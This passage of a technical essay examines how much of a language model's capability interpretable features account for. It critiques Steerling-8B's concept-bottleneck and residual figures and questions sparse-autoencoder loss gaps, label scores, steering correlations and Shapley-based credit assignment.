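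Here $k_i$ and $u_j$ are the activations, $K_i$ and $U_j$ are the directions, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever the concepts leave over. The output layer computes a score, called a logit, for each vocabulary token $y$ by multiplying the state by that token's weights $W_y$. Multiplication distributes over the sum, so the score splits the same way:

$$\text{logit}(y) = \hat{k}^\top W_y + \hat{u}^\top W_y + \varepsilon^\top W_y$$

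where $\hat{k}$ and $\hat{u}$ are the supervised and discovered sums. The finished model uses at most 32 supervised and 128 discovered concepts at a time, so up to 160 concept terms and one residual term make up each score.

Like a dictionary's error term, the residual makes the parts add up exactly, so Steerling makes the same predictions as it would if the output layer received $h$ directly. Its benchmark scores measure the cost of training with the concept module, and they don't show how well it would predict from concepts alone. For that, someone has to remove parts of the sum, as with a dictionary:

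| Output layer receives | Equivalent run with a dictionary | What the company reports |
|---|---|---|
| All three parts | Original run | Full benchmark results |
| Supervised and discovered concepts | Full-dictionary run | A small effect on several benchmarks |
| Supervised concepts only | Labeled-only run | No result among its seven pretraining ablations |

The missing run would come closest to measuring how much named features can do by themselves. It needs no new training, because the weights are public and a researcher would only have to set the other two parts to zero and measure the loss.

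### What the training rewards

A model trained only to predict text could leave the concepts empty and send everything through the residual. The company used three extra losses and a form of random deletion to prevent this.

The first loss compares the supervised activations with the annotations. An annotation marks a concept as present somewhere in a passage without giving the token, so the model combines its activations $k_t$ at the passage's tokens into one probability:

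$$p(\text{concept in passage}) = 1 - \prod_t (1 - k_t)$$

One strong activation or many weak ones can satisfy this loss. For example, an activation of 0.1 on each of 20 tokens gives a probability of 88%. The annotations therefore only loosely constrain where a concept is active.

A second loss trains the discovered concepts to reproduce what remains of $h$ after subtracting the annotated concepts. A third penalizes linear correlation between the supervised and discovered parts, so that they carry different information. The company also applied dropout to the residual, randomly zeroing it at a rate of 10% in the main training run and 30% in a shorter final phase, so that the model couldn't depend on it completely.

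### A share of the logits is not a share of the performance

To measure how much of the output goes through concepts, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* uses this ratio:

$$\text{concept contribution} = \frac{|\hat{k}^\top W_y| + |\hat{u}^\top W_y|}{|\hat{k}^\top W_y| + |\hat{u}^\top W_y| + |\varepsilon^\top W_y|}$$

On average it was 85.1% after the main training run and 87.6% after the final phase, leaving 12.4% for the residual. A fit to smaller models had predicted 91.9%, so the residual's share was about 1.5 times the predicted 8.1%.

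The ratio combines supervised and discovered concepts. The only outside measurement that separates them comes from an engineer's trial of the model, described in *Can You See What's Inside?* (Morishige, 2026). For the sentence "Python is a popular programming language", supervised concepts accounted for 7% to 18% of the contribution at each token, and discovered concepts for most of it. One short sentence is very weak evidence, and the trial may not have used the same formula. If the split is typical, most of the 87.6% comes from concepts that had no name when the model learned to use them.

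Neither figure says how much worse the model would predict without a given part. A part that raises every token's logit equally has no effect on the probabilities, however large its share. Suppose a model is again choosing between "Paris", "Lyon" and "the", and its three parts contribute as follows:

| Part | Contribution (Paris, Lyon, the) | Share of the "Paris" logit | Loss gap if removed (nats) |
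|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised concepts | (5, 5, 5) | 56% | 0 |
| Discovered concepts | (2, 2, −1) | 22% | 0.11 |
| Residual | (2, 0, 0) | 22% | 0.58 |

With the supervised concepts, discovered concepts and residual all present, the model gives "Paris" a probability of 88%. The supervised concepts have the largest share, but removing them changes nothing. The residual has the same share as the discovered concepts, but removing it hurts the prediction over five times as much, because only the residual separates "Paris" from "Lyon". The concept contribution here is 78%, yet the model can't choose the right city without the residual.

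The supervised concepts could still matter a lot despite the 7% to 18% in Morishige's trial, because they might contain the differences that decide between likely tokens.

### Two tests without the residual

Guide Labs removed the residual in two ways, with different results. *Steerling-8B* (2026), the post that announced the model, reports that deleting the residual from the trained 8-billion-parameter model at test time had only a small effect on several standard benchmarks. This is good evidence that the model does not rely mainly on the residual for those tasks, but the post reports only benchmark accuracy, not the change in loss.

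For the second test, the technical report's appendix compares two models of about 1.5 billion parameters, one trained with the residual and one without, on up to 30 billion tokens. The model without the residual had a higher loss from the start and never caught up. It scored about 31% on HellaSwag, while the model with the residual scored 36%. Guessing scores 25%, so removing the residual eliminated nearly half of the improvement over chance. The model's concept contribution was 100% because it had no other component that could contribute. The company called the penalty large and persistent, and kept the residual in Steerling.

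Surprisingly, a model does worse when it is trained without the residual than when the residual is removed after training. Training may explain the difference. The company blocks the training signal that would otherwise flow back through the discovered concepts, so the residual is probably one of the main routes by which prediction errors reach the layers below. A model trained without it may learn more slowly, even if a finished model could do without it. The 8-billion-parameter model also trained on about 45 times as much text, and dropout prepared it for a missing residual. Measuring that model's loss without the residual would help to identify the cause.

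Compression also limits how well the concepts can represent the final state. To save parameters, the company compressed the matrix of discovered directions, so all 101,196 of them lie in a 256-dimensional subspace of the 4,096-dimensional state. In small models, an uncompressed matrix raised the concept contribution from about 80% to 90% with no clear change in performance. Part of the residual therefore comes from the compression and isn't necessarily information that no concept could express.

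*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), an earlier paper by the company's own researchers, describes a module with no residual, in which the output layer receives only $\hat{k} + \hat{u}$. They trained models of three sizes with and without the module, and the average accuracies on five benchmarks were nearly the same. This result is hard to reconcile with the large penalty in the later test. Compression of the discovered directions could explain some of the difference, if the earlier models didn't use it.

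### Is the cost a fixed offset?

The strongest claim for Steerling's design is that the concept module reduces performance by a small amount that doesn't grow with scale. Ismail and colleagues called this reduction a "fixed tax". To test the claim, the company trained two kinds of model with and without the module at a range of sizes, according to its technical report. Autoregressive models, like most language models, predict the next token. Diffusion models such as Steerling fill in masked tokens, here in blocks of 64 and in any order within a block. The company then fitted a power law, $L = a\,C^{-b}$, to the lowest loss $L$ at each compute budget $C$.

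| Kind of model | Exponent $b$ without concepts | Exponent $b$ with concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 0.060 | 0.070 |
| Diffusion | 0.053 | 0.072 |

A larger exponent means that the loss falls faster with compute. The models with concepts improve faster, so the offset shrinks as compute increases. The main worry about building in interpretability is that this penalty would grow. The company attributes the faster improvement to the smallest models, in which the concept module is so large that it distorts the comparison. The module makes up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest model and 4% in Steerling. If the company is right, the faster improvement would fade as models grow, and the remaining offset could be larger than the fitted lines suggest.

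The two fits also overlap across only a tenfold range of compute. The company describes the scaling study as covering three orders of magnitude, but the budgets run from $6 \times 10^{18}$ to $10^{20}$ operations for models without concepts and from $10^{19}$ to about $3 \times 10^{20}$ for models with them. The estimates of the irreducible loss are another reason not to extrapolate. For autoregressive models, adding the module lowers the estimate from 1.86 to 1.19 nats, which would imply, implausibly, that a very large model predicts text far better with a bottleneck than without one.

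Even a constant offset could waste a lot of compute. With an exponent of 0.060, a loss that is 3% higher matches that of a model trained with about 61% of the compute. If the lines stay parallel, a developer would effectively lose about 39% of its compute at every scale, including the largest training runs.

Steerling had a final loss of 2.72, close to the 2.61 predicted by a curve fitted only to much smaller models with concept modules. The forecast doesn't show how much loss the module adds, because the curve describes models that already have one. Its error of 0.11 nats is also as large as the loss increase from splicing a recent dictionary into Gemma-2-2B, so an increase of that size from the module could go unnoticed. Readers also can't compare the 2.72 with the losses of ordinary language models, because for diffusion models the figure estimates an upper bound on the loss, and the company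 found that the choice of estimator can change it by up to a nat.

### Comparison with models of similar size

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* compares Steerling's benchmark scores with those of other developers' models, all trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. The direct test would instead compare Steerling with an otherwise identical 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same data without the concept module. The last column below leaves out the math benchmark GSM8K.

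| Model | Training compute relative to Steerling | Average of seven benchmarks | Average without GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 | 52.9 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | about 2 | 48.2 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 49.3 | 54.6 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 61.8 | 60.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 67.3 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5 | 60.4 | 62.8 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | about 16 | 60.0 | 61.9 |

The company says that Steerling scores within about 10% of these models on average and beats those with comparable compute budgets. The first claim is roughly right, since the six other models average 57.8. The second claim omits LLaDA, another diffusion model, which scores ten points higher than Steerling with about twice the compute.

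Steerling's lead over LLaMA 2 and DeepSeek depends entirely on GSM8K. Its GSM8K score rose from 14% to 44% in the final training phase, in which math made up about a tenth of the data. Both older models are ahead on the other six benchmarks combined. Differences in training data can easily affect scores more than a concept module does, so this table shows that a model with a concept module can be reasonably capable but provides little evidence of how much the module reduces performance. Morishige looked for independent benchmarks in March 2026 and found none.

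### Do the names match how the model uses the concepts?

In *simulus shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, simulus objects that training against concept labels could make the model look interpretable without the concepts having a causal effect on its decisions. The last step of the computation avoids this problem by design, because each concept's term is part of the logit and deleting the term changes the logit by exactly the term's value.

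The names are more open to doubt than the computed effects, because a concept can carry information that its name doesn't cover. The technical report calls this concept leakage and gives the example of a "sports" concept that also carries information about gender. A reader would misunderstand an attribution to that concept even if it were numerically correct.

One of the company's experiments shows how easily this can happen. During training, the company sometimes replaced the model's supervised activations with the annotations, which keeps the rest of the model from using a concept for other purposes. It kept doing this half of the time in one small model and phased it out early in another. A language model then rated, from 1 to 5, how well each concept's name fits the tokens the concept promotes most. The ratings reached about 3.7 in the first model and stalled near 2.6 in the second, although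 the two models performed equally well. The match between a concept's name and its use therefore depends on training choices that ordinary performance measures don't reveal. Encouragingly, Steerling's rating held at 3.77 after a final training phase that ended with no replacement.

Some of the concepts are unclear before the model learns anything. People who saw only a concept's most characteristic words recognized a coherent concept in 55% of cases and found the words incoherent or noisy in 17%. Other participants rated names for these word lists without knowing who wrote them and preferred the automatically generated names to ones people had written, so the names are about as good as the word lists allow.

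Guide Labs also reports that Steerling detects supervised concepts in new text with an AUC of 96.2% (the same measure as the AUROC that Smith and colleagues used for their probes). But with 33,732 concepts, even this AUC would mean that about 1,300 absent concepts score above a present one on average, if the figure holds within a single passage. The model uses only its top 32 concepts. Some of the concepts counted as absent may really be present, because the annotations are incomplete.

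The discovered concepts get their names after training, as dictionary latents do. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes naming each concept to fit the vocabulary tokens that its direction promotes most. The examples include a concept for British spelling and another for the word "you" in six languages. On a coherence score calculated from the model's representations, discovered concepts mostly fall between 0.20 and 0.30 and supervised ones between 0.35 and 0.45. A language model given each concept's name and top tokens rated both groups about equally crisp. Neither measure tests whether a concept's name predicts when the concept is active, which was the weak point of English labels for dictionary latents.

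### The layers beneath the concepts

Steerling's concepts appear only after its last layer. All 32 layers compute with ordinary, unlabeled activations, and the company says it does not claim that people can understand the whole model.

The company's steering experiments suggest that the lower layers don't automatically share the concepts' directions. To steer the model toward a concept, the company adds the concept's direction to the state at several layers before the bottleneck. After the main training run, about a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the company steered. Judges rated how well the text expressed the target concept at an average of 1.07 out of 2, slightly higher than the 0.91 from simply asking for the concept in the prompt. But writing quality was lower with steering, at 0.97 compared with 1.59 with a prompt.

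The company's explanation is that the model had never encountered such additions in training. The company therefore added short training phases to teach the model to respond to them, and the scores rose to 1.25 for the concept and 1.06 for quality. Because the ability to steer the lower layers came partly from this separate training, it isn't evidence that those layers already worked with these concepts.

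A bottleneck at the end of a model can also miss the reasoning that leads to an answer. To answer the question about the spider's legs, a model has to represent "spider" in its middle layers, but by the last layer it needs only the number. Steerling's concept for small numbers could account for most of the logit for "8" without showing that the model had used "spider" to get there.

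## What share of capability do these numbers assign to nameable features?

They don't assign one, although it is easy to read them as if they did. With the dictionary of Gao and colleagues spliced in, GPT-4 predicts text like a model trained with 10% of its compute, which seems to mean that nameable features carry 10% of GPT-4's capability. That conclusion needs four assumptions besides the measurement:

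1. Two models with the same average loss have the same capabilities.
2. A model trained with 10% of the compute has 10% of the capability.
3. Whatever the spliced model can still do is what the latents carry, and whatever it can't do is what they lack.
4. The latents are features that people can name and understand.

Equal loss is weak evidence of equal capability. When Anthropic's researchers deleted named directions from Claude, its two-step reasoning collapsed, though its predictions of ordinary text changed little. A spliced model could also be more capable than an ordinary model with the same loss. GPT-4 keeps all its weights during a splice, so it may do worse on easy words but still recall rare facts that a model trained with a tenth of the compute never learned.

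### Compute is not a unit of capability

Under the original Chinchilla constants, a compute-optimal model trained with 10% of the original model's compute has about 35% of its parameters and 28% of its training tokens. The smaller model's reducible loss is 43% higher, so the original model's is 70% as large. Someone could describe the same result as 10%, 28%, 35% or 70%, and none of these percentages measures what the model can do.

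Benchmarks give higher percentages than comparisons based on training compute. With recent dictionaries, Gemma-2-2B has the loss of a model trained with 40% to 67% of the compute. When researchers spliced in a dictionary and tested the model on benchmarks, it kept 79% of its above-chance score on exam questions and 86% on everyday descriptions. The dictionaries weren't all the same, but the difference is large enough to matter.

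Compute-equivalent fractions also don't add up the way shares of a whole should. In the invented dictionary with 10,000 latents, the run with all latents matched a model trained with 47% of the compute. The same formula gives 0.4% for the labeled latents alone and 0.009% for the unlabeled latents alone, so nearly all of the 47% depends on having both groups.

### Why 10% may be too high

GPT-4's figure comes from a run that kept all 16 million latents, including those nobody could name. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a large fraction of the latent activations they sampled at random, especially in GPT-4, did not yet fit a single clear concept. Deleting the unlabeled latents would almost certainly raise the loss further, so the 10% is best read as an upper bound on the share of capability that this one dictionary's labeled latents account for. There is no lower bound because nobody has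 published a run with only the labeled latents.

The splice also restricts only one layer. A dictionary at the last layer could reproduce a model's predictions almost perfectly without showing how the model arrived at them. In GPT-4, five sixths of the network runs on unlabeled activations before the splice, and the compute-equivalent fraction includes all that work in the dictionary's score. But with dictionaries in 15 of its 32 layers, Llama-3.1-8B barely did better than a uniform guess.

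A dictionary can also score well by capturing a few common patterns. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, showed this with artificial activations whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation from about 20 of them, with some directions active far more often than others. They then trained four types of dictionary, each with 3,200 latents and about 20 active at a time. All four explained 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, almost all of them the most frequent ones, while the TopK type recovered 43%.

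The same dictionary can capture 71% of the variance in activations but 8% of the features. The gap may be smaller for GPT-4, which has a TopK dictionary, and the experiment measured variance, not loss. But frequent features would probably dominate average loss too, since they affect the most tokens.

A wider dictionary can also raise the score. The infinitely wide dictionary that Gao and colleagues describe would score 100% with only one active latent per token, but each latent's label could do little more than restate the text that activated it.

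### Why 10% may be too low

The later layers never received reconstructions in training, so some of the lost performance may come from unfamiliar input, not missing content. Experiments in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) bear on this. The researchers placed a small trainable correction after the dictionary:

$$y = \hat{x} + UV\hat{x}$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the dictionary's reconstruction, and $U$ and $V$ are narrow matrices. The correction's only input is the reconstruction, so it can't recover any information about the original activation that the dictionary lost. It still achieved roughly 60% of the loss reduction that came from fine-tuning the dictionary itself, so part of the gap can be repaired without restoring missing content.

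Such repairs can change the compute-equivalent fraction considerably. Chen, Engels and Tegmark trained adapters for Gemma-2-2B that raise the fraction from about 40% to 56% without changing the dictionary weights.

The missing part may also be nameable with a better dictionary. Gao and colleagues found that larger models in GPT-4's family need more latents to reach the same squared error at a fixed number of active latents, so GPT-4's low fraction could mean that 16 million latents are too few. But more latents alone may not be enough. The scaling law they fitted to GPT-4 dictionaries includes a term that doesn't shrink with width, and with 32 active latents this term leaves about 20% of the variance unexplained. The infinitely wide dictionary shows that the law can't hold at every width, but if it holds at realistic sizes, better training or a different kind of dictionary would have to supply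 the rest.

OpenAI did not train GPT-4 to run through a dictionary. A model trained that way from the start might do more of its computation with named concepts. Guide Labs' results give limited support to this possibility, since its small models did clearly worse when they had to predict without the unnamed part of their computation.

Some of these errors make the 10% too high and others make it too low. Their sizes are unknown, so the figure can't be corrected.

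### Does a good label show understanding?

Calling a latent nameable suggests that its label describes something the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this by training dictionaries on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights, which have learned nothing. For each dictionary, Llama 3.1 70B labeled 100 latents and then used the labels to judge which tokens activated them.

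In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained model and its random copies overlapped. The only scores near chance came from a control in which a trained model received fresh random noise in place of each token, so the same word had a different input each time. A transformer with random weights can't predict text, so its latents carry no capability, yet many of them would count as labeled.

This is probably because random weights still preserve which token the model received. Most latents from the random copies responded to one or a handful of tokens. A label that names a single word is easy to write and confirm, but it describes the input text, which can be read without a dictionary.

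Heap and colleagues found that latents in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, a sign of more abstract features, while those in the random copies stayed simple. Scores for trained and random models also differed more when the models were small, so they don't conclude that dictionaries find nothing in trained models. Their results are still a reason to distrust an average label score, and to run the same test on a random model before reporting one.

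Korznikov and colleagues instead kept the trained model and randomized part of the dictionary. In Gemma-2-2B, a standard dictionary had an average label score of 0.90, and a dictionary whose output directions had to stay close to random starting points scored 0.88. The similar scores are less damaging than they sound because the constrained dictionary could still learn a great deal. Its directions only had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, which left training free to set up to 36% of each direction's squared length in a space of 2,304 dimensions.

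Stricter controls did worse. A dictionary whose output directions were fixed at random values explained 58% of the variance, compared with 85% for a fully trained one of the same type. Another dictionary with fixed random directions scored 0.57 to 0.62 on a test of changing one fact about an entity without disturbing others, while its trained counterpart scored 0.72 to 0.74. The trained dictionaries scored higher on both measures, but by less than the usual interpretation of these measures implies. Korznikov and colleagues criticize how researchers evaluate dictionaries, but they don't claim that dictionaries learn nothing.

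The label score is repeatable. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran it five times on one Gemma Scope dictionary and got an average of 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004. It is harder to check that the score measures the right thing. Chanin tested other measures on artificial activations with known features, but that test doesn't work for the label score because the activations don't come from text, so a labeling model has nothing to describe.

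Some alternative measures do distinguish trained dictionaries from random baselines. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) scored dictionaries on photos of birds and everyday scenes by matching latents to annotated concepts. These scores dropped sharply for an untrained dictionary and for random activations, while an existing measure hardly changed. A similar test for language models would need text with reliable annotations for thousands of concepts.

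### Labels and steering

Someone who understands a latent should be able to predict what strengthening it will do. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* compared label scores with steering scores for 90 dictionaries, covering three language models, five architectures and six levels of sparsity. Steering meant adding a latent's output direction to the residual stream while the model wrote. A judge model then rated whether the text expressed the intended concept, followed the instruction and read fluently.

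The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between the two scores was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, this means that the dictionary with better labels was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs of dictionaries, compared with 50% by chance.

The correlation was strongest, at 0.54, among dictionaries with about 50 active latents per token. With about 520 active latents, it was −0.22, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. When the researchers selected the latents that most changed the model's confidence in its next token, steering improved, but the correlation with label scores fell to about zero.

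A label usually describes the texts that activate a latent, while steering depends on what the latent's direction does to later layers, so a weak link between the two isn't surprising. A high share of labeled latents is therefore little evidence of how well researchers can predict or control the model's behavior. Steering doesn't measure capability either, because a latent can be useless for steering on its own when the model uses it together with others.

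### When the order of removal changes the answer

Even with a perfect dictionary and perfect labels, there would be no single correct value for the labeled latents' share of capability, because the effect of removing one part of the model depends on which other parts are still there.

For example, two latents, one labeled and one unlabeled, might help a model predict how many legs a spider has. If the model gives the right answer a probability of 90% with both latents and 1% with neither, together they lower the loss on that token by 4.5 nats. The table shows how much removing the labeled latent raises the loss, depending on whether the unlabeled one is still present.

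| How the latents combine | Cost if the labeled latent goes first | Cost if the unlabeled latent goes first | Labeled share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR: either one is enough | 0 nats | 4.5 nats | 0% or 100% |
| AND: the model needs both | 4.5 nats | 0 nats | 100% or 0% |
| ADDER: their effects add up | 2.25 nats | 2.25 nats | 50% |

If both latents represent "spider", the model can use either. Removing the labeled one first doesn't change the loss, so it seems to carry 0% of the capability. Removing it after the unlabeled one raises the loss by the full 4.5 nats, so it seems to carry 100%. If instead one latent represents "spider" and the other represents the question about legs, the model needs both, and the labeled latent seems to carry 100% when removed first and 0% when removed second.

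The names for these three patterns come from *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* by Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), who looked for the patterns in the connections between a model's attention heads and MLP blocks. They found that OR patterns typically link backup routes for the same function, while AND patterns often join routes for different functions that a task requires. They also proved that removing parts from an intact run can't reveal a complete OR pattern, and that restoring parts to a disrupted run can't reveal a complete AND pattern.

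### What an average over orders would settle

Game theory has a standard way to divide credit among players who depend on one another. The Shapley value, from the 1950s, is the gain from adding a player, averaged over every order in which the players could join. For a model split into $n$ parts, the value of part $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\Big[\,v(B_\pi \text{ and } i) - v(B_\pi)\Big]$$

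The sum runs over all $n!$ orders $\pi$, and $B_\pi$ is the set of parts that come before part $i$ in order $\pi$. The function $v$ measures how much a group of parts lowers the loss compared with having none of them. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (2023) contrasts this method with removing features one at a time, which may miss their interactions.

With two parts, the formula averages the results from the two possible orders. In the invented dictionary with 10,000 latents, the labeled latents lower the loss by 4 nats when added first and by 2.5 when added last. The average is 3.25 of the 5 nats, so the labeled latents get 65% and the unlabeled latents get 35%. These shares add up to 100% and no longer depend on the order chosen. The calculation requires only four runs, or eight if the error term counts as a third part. With thousands of separate latents, there are far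 too many combinations to run, so researchers would have to sample orders at random.

The average also hides information. In all three rows of the table about the spider, the labeled latent gets a Shapley share of 50%, although in one case it can answer the question alone and in another it is useless alone. According to *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (2024), the method assumes that features combine roughly linearly, which is usually wrong for deep networks, and researchers therefore also measure the interaction. For two parts, a simple version is

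$$v(\text{both}) - v(\text{labeled}) - v(\text{unlabeled})$$

This is −4.5 nats for the OR pattern, +4.5 for AND and 0 for ADDER. In the 10,000-latent dictionary it is −1.5, so the two groups partly duplicate each other. The two orders give a range of 50% to 80%, which is more informative here than the average of 65%.

Even with averaging, the share depends on how the model is divided into parts. Suppose the unlabeled "spider" latent splits into two latents in a wider dictionary, and either one is enough by itself. The labeled latent is now one of three interchangeable latents, so its share falls from one half to one third, even though the model hasn't changed. Treating all unlabeled latents as one group avoids this problem, but then the result depends on the grouping.

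The labeled latents' share of the credit also depends on the scale, falling from 65% to 50% in the same four runs if $v$ is the compute-equivalent fraction instead of the loss in nats. It depends on what replaces a removed part, too. *Order-sensitive Shapley Values for Evaluating Conceptual Soundness of NLP Models* (2022) describes two options. Researchers can fill in values that normally occur with the remaining features, or they can ignore such correlations and see how the model reacts to unusual combinations. Zero ablation and mean ablation both ignore the correlations, so a Shapley share based on either still includes damage from unfamiliar input.

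### Explaining a model and using a dictionary

A large loss gap still matters. If an explanation of GPT-4 predicts text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute, it may omit most of what the other nine tenths added. The omissions probably include the abilities that set GPT-4 apart from weaker models. A researcher who claims to have explained GPT-4 then has to show that the missing part doesn't matter, and good labels for the remaining latents aren't evidence of that.

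Defenders of dictionaries reply that most uses don't require a complete explanation. Suppose GPT-4 does twice as well as a weaker model on some task, and a set of latents preserves 80% of GPT-4's performance on it. Those latents have captured something the weaker model lacks, regardless of the loss on other text. Researchers can also use a dictionary to form hypotheses, then test them in the unaltered model, which still includes the error term.

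Both arguments are sound, but they concern different claims. A researcher can show that a certain latent makes a model more likely to mention rabbits just by changing that latent and observing the effect. But to show that a model has no hidden way of recognizing a test, the researcher has to account for everything the model could use. A large loss gap rules out that kind of claim, and a small gap isn't enough to establish it, because a model can lose a whole ability while its average loss barely changes.

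Usefulness needs separate evidence, and the available measures are less reliable than they seem. Chanin audited six measures from SAEBench, the suite of tests that Karvonen and colleagues built. Two of them test whether deleting a few latents removes one concept and spares the rest. When the tests deleted 500 latents at a time, dictionaries scored worse on both as training progressed. On several measures, which of four similar dictionaries scored best depended on the random seed used in training. The most reliable measure trains simple classifiers on a few latents across 113 datasets, and even that had trouble separating close variants. A dictionary with a low compute-equivalent fraction may therefore still be useful, though a good benchmark score is only weak evidence that it is. The most direct evidence is a comparison with simpler methods on the dictionary's intended task.
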